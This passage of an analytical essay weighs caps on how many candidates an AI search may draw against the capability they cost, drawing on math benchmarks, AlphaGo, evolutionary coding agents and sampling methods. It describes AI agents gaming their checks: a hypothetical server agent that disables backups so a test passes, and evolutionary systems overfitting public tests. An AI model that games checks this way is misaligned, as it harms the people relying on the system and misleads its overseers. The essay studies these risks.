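For open research problems, the length of each attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, with Lean checking every proof. With one $300 attempt at each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2, at a total cost of roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the number solved to 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

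Each of the three additional problems was solved in a third to a half of the attempts, so a cap of 16 attempts would not have prevented those solutions. Most of the other problems got only two to five attempts, so we don't know what thousands would find. The two successful benchmark attempts took 15 and 16 hours of working time, so counting attempts greatly understates the amount of search.

A stronger proposer loses less capability under the same cap, because it gives good answers more probability. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of the 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model, with full solutions to 63% of those 372. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary compute each, which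 rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents OpenAI had used before.

Some results still take a lot of searching. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a research version of Claude that tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, none of which worked. In a second session, about 60 subagents worked for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Only two of the subagents developed the key ideas. A strict limit on the number of ideas would have ended this search early, although the subagents shared their work and so can't be counted as N independent samples.

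Agents that choose among a few commands at each step may need far fewer candidates. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a small model proposed terminal commands and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them. Increasing the candidates per step from 4 to 8 raised task success only from 64.6% to 68.0%.

Training can also reduce the benefit of a large search. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a common pattern in which reasoning training raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. For such a model, capping N loses less capability than it would have before the training.

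### Move 37 and likelihood cutoffs

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's policy network selects moves and first learned from games between human experts, while its value network predicts the winner. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised professional commentators. In a statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000.

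A 0.1% cutoff on that probability would have removed move 37, however highly the value network rated it. Capping the number of samples would have had nearly the same effect. A search that drew 100 moves from a model of human play would have included move 37 only 1% of the time.

The example shows that a cutoff can remove an excellent choice, but one game can't show how much strength AlphaGo would have lost, because it might have won with a more ordinary move. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played and led to AlphaGo's only defeat in the match.

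Strange choices also carry unusually little risk in Go, because the rules define winning completely and a bad move harms nothing outside the game. Neither is true for an agent on a live server, so a command with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model deserves more suspicion than an equally improbable Go move.

### Systems that evolve programs

Some discovery systems that evolve programs can work with few candidates. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used their system to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's solution with 150 candidate programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve favors high-scoring programs that it has not yet modified often, and it filters out new programs that are too similar to old ones. It also sends more of the work to whichever language model has recently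 produced the largest improvements. Because each new program builds on earlier winners, the limits for choosing the best of 150 independent samples do not apply to such a search.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of these agents, each with 100 rounds. The final best program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, the researchers then gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score.

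Once earlier rounds had built a good prompt, a fairly good program was often an ordinary output for the model. In such cases, a low cap on candidates in each round might lose little capability. But selection also produced the good prompt, so safety tests on ordinary prompts may not apply to it.

Some of the late gains don't require more output from the language model. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned only the numerical constants in programs taken from the middle of mathematical runs, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. A developer could stop the evolution early and recover much of the lost improvement with ordinary numerical optimization, which is easier to restrict than writing new code.

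### Sharpening the model's own distribution

A search can also improve answers by favoring those to which the proposer already assigns high probability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use no external scorer. They aim to sample complete answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the proposer's probability for the whole answer and α is 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

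Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose a model begins its answer with "First" 44% of the time and always reaches the same solution from there. The other 56% of the time it begins with "Let" and reaches one of two other solutions, with a probability of 28% each. With α = 2, sharpening whole answers raises the probability of the "First" solution to 55%. Sharpening one token at a time lowers it to 38%, because "Let" is the more likely opening.

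Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution by repeated rewriting, as QAlign does, but use the proposer's own probabilities instead of an external score. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
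| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpened sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, while generating about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. But low temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500, with almost no extra computation. The programming comparison can also overstate the method's advantage. Training another model, Phi-3.5-mini, on mathematics lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which made the trained model easy to beat.

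Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that samplers of this kind don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In practice they mainly keep the most likely text. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 67.2% with best-of-N using its own average log-probability as the score, and 70.6% with a recent sharpening method.

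The gains were much smaller for the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what a developer would deploy. Ordinary samples from it scored 73.1%, and the best result, 78.4%, came from additional training to match the sharpened distribution. Ordinary training therefore already brings out much of the ability that sharpening brings out in a base model.

Sharpening can also lower accuracy when a majority vote chooses the final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it did so in seven of nine settings, by as much as 18.5 points. Suppose three lines of reasoning with probabilities of 15% each lead to the right answer, one with 30% leads to a wrong answer, and the rest are rare. Without sharpening, the right answer wins the vote by 45% to 30%, but sharpening with α = 4 gives the wrong answer about 84% of the probability.

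For the original server agent, the same sharpening would reduce deletions of the backups to about four in a trillion. But the agent would also list directories 97% of the time, because that useless action is its most likely one. Like a likelihood penalty, sharpening favors likely wordings over likely behaviors, so the cautious agent with a million ways of asking permission would almost never ask. Karan and Du measured accuracy and general helpfulness, so their results don't show how sharpening affects refusals.

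### Compute, lost results and human time

Some forms of restraint require more compute but don't reduce capability. Choosing among whole plans can take many more samples than choosing at each step, but a developer can pay for those samples or for a stronger proposer. Brown and colleagues found that, at 2024 prices, five attempts from the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite faults for about $11, while one attempt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. A developer with a strict cap on attempts might have to choose the more expensive model because it needs fewer attempts.

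More compute can't recover an answer that the rule excludes. If a repair appears once in 10,000 samples, best-of-16 finds it only 0.16% of the time. The developer has to make the repair more likely, perhaps with a hint from an engineer. If the hint raises its probability to 1 in 20, best-of-16 finds it 56% of the time. The hint could also make harmful outputs more likely, so the developer needs to run new safety tests.

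People's time is harder to budget for. They have to rate outputs to set a threshold or temperature, repeat the work when the proposer changes, and handle the cases that the system declines. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 faults a day, and 50 of them have a correct repair that it proposes once in 200 samples. With a limit of 16 draws, it passes about 46 of those 50 to a person. At 20 minutes each, these repairs take more than 15 hours of work a day. None of the experiments described so far measured this time, and paying for it could easily cost more than the compute.

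### Would developers accept these costs?

Each candidate costs money, so developers already have a reason to draw few of them. But the cheapest searches tend to select at every step or reuse winning outputs as prompts, and those designs have the weakest guarantees against amplification. A developer who wants a firm limit may have to pay more than a competitor for the same answer.

Competitive pressure to loosen search limits should be mild where good answers are common. If a cap of 16 candidates barely changes the quality of customer emails, a rival gains little by removing it. The pressure is much stronger in drug design or research mathematics, where one success can be worth more than the cost of thousands of failures. A rival who draws 10,000 candidates may find something that a developer who keeps the cap cannot. Developers will therefore probably accept limits on routine work and resist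 them in discovery, unless customers or regulators insist. This prediction is based on incentives rather than observed behavior.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to agree on limits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a developer respected a limit, and nobody can work out how many published results a limit would have prevented.

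### Why an exact checker does not remove the danger

When a task has an exact checker, a larger search has no scoring errors to exploit, so the main accuracy argument for limiting search doesn't apply. Capping search also loses the most capability on these tasks.

The safety argument still holds because a checker tests only the stated goal. Suppose a scheduled job on a server has failed, and a test shows whether it runs again. The agent proposes a proper repair once in 10,000 samples, but once in 1,000 it proposes turning off the job's backup step, which also makes the job run. If the agent searches until a candidate passes, it turns off the backups 91% of the time, even though the test is accurate. With a cap of 16 samples, it turns them off 1.6% of the time, finds the proper repair 0.16% of the time, and otherwise gives up.

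Many checkers are also less exact than they seem. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. If a faulty repair passes such a test once in 100 tries, a search that submits 100 such repairs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In Pelleriti and colleagues' study, two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the programming problems examined. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the problem setup.

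Formal mathematics is the strongest case for searching without a cap. A proof has no effect on a server, and Epoch AI used a proof checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Four days after OpenAI's release appeared, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for its results, although 42% of them came with complete Lean proofs. Lean checks only the finished proof, so an agent that runs programs while looking for one still needs limits on what those programs can access.
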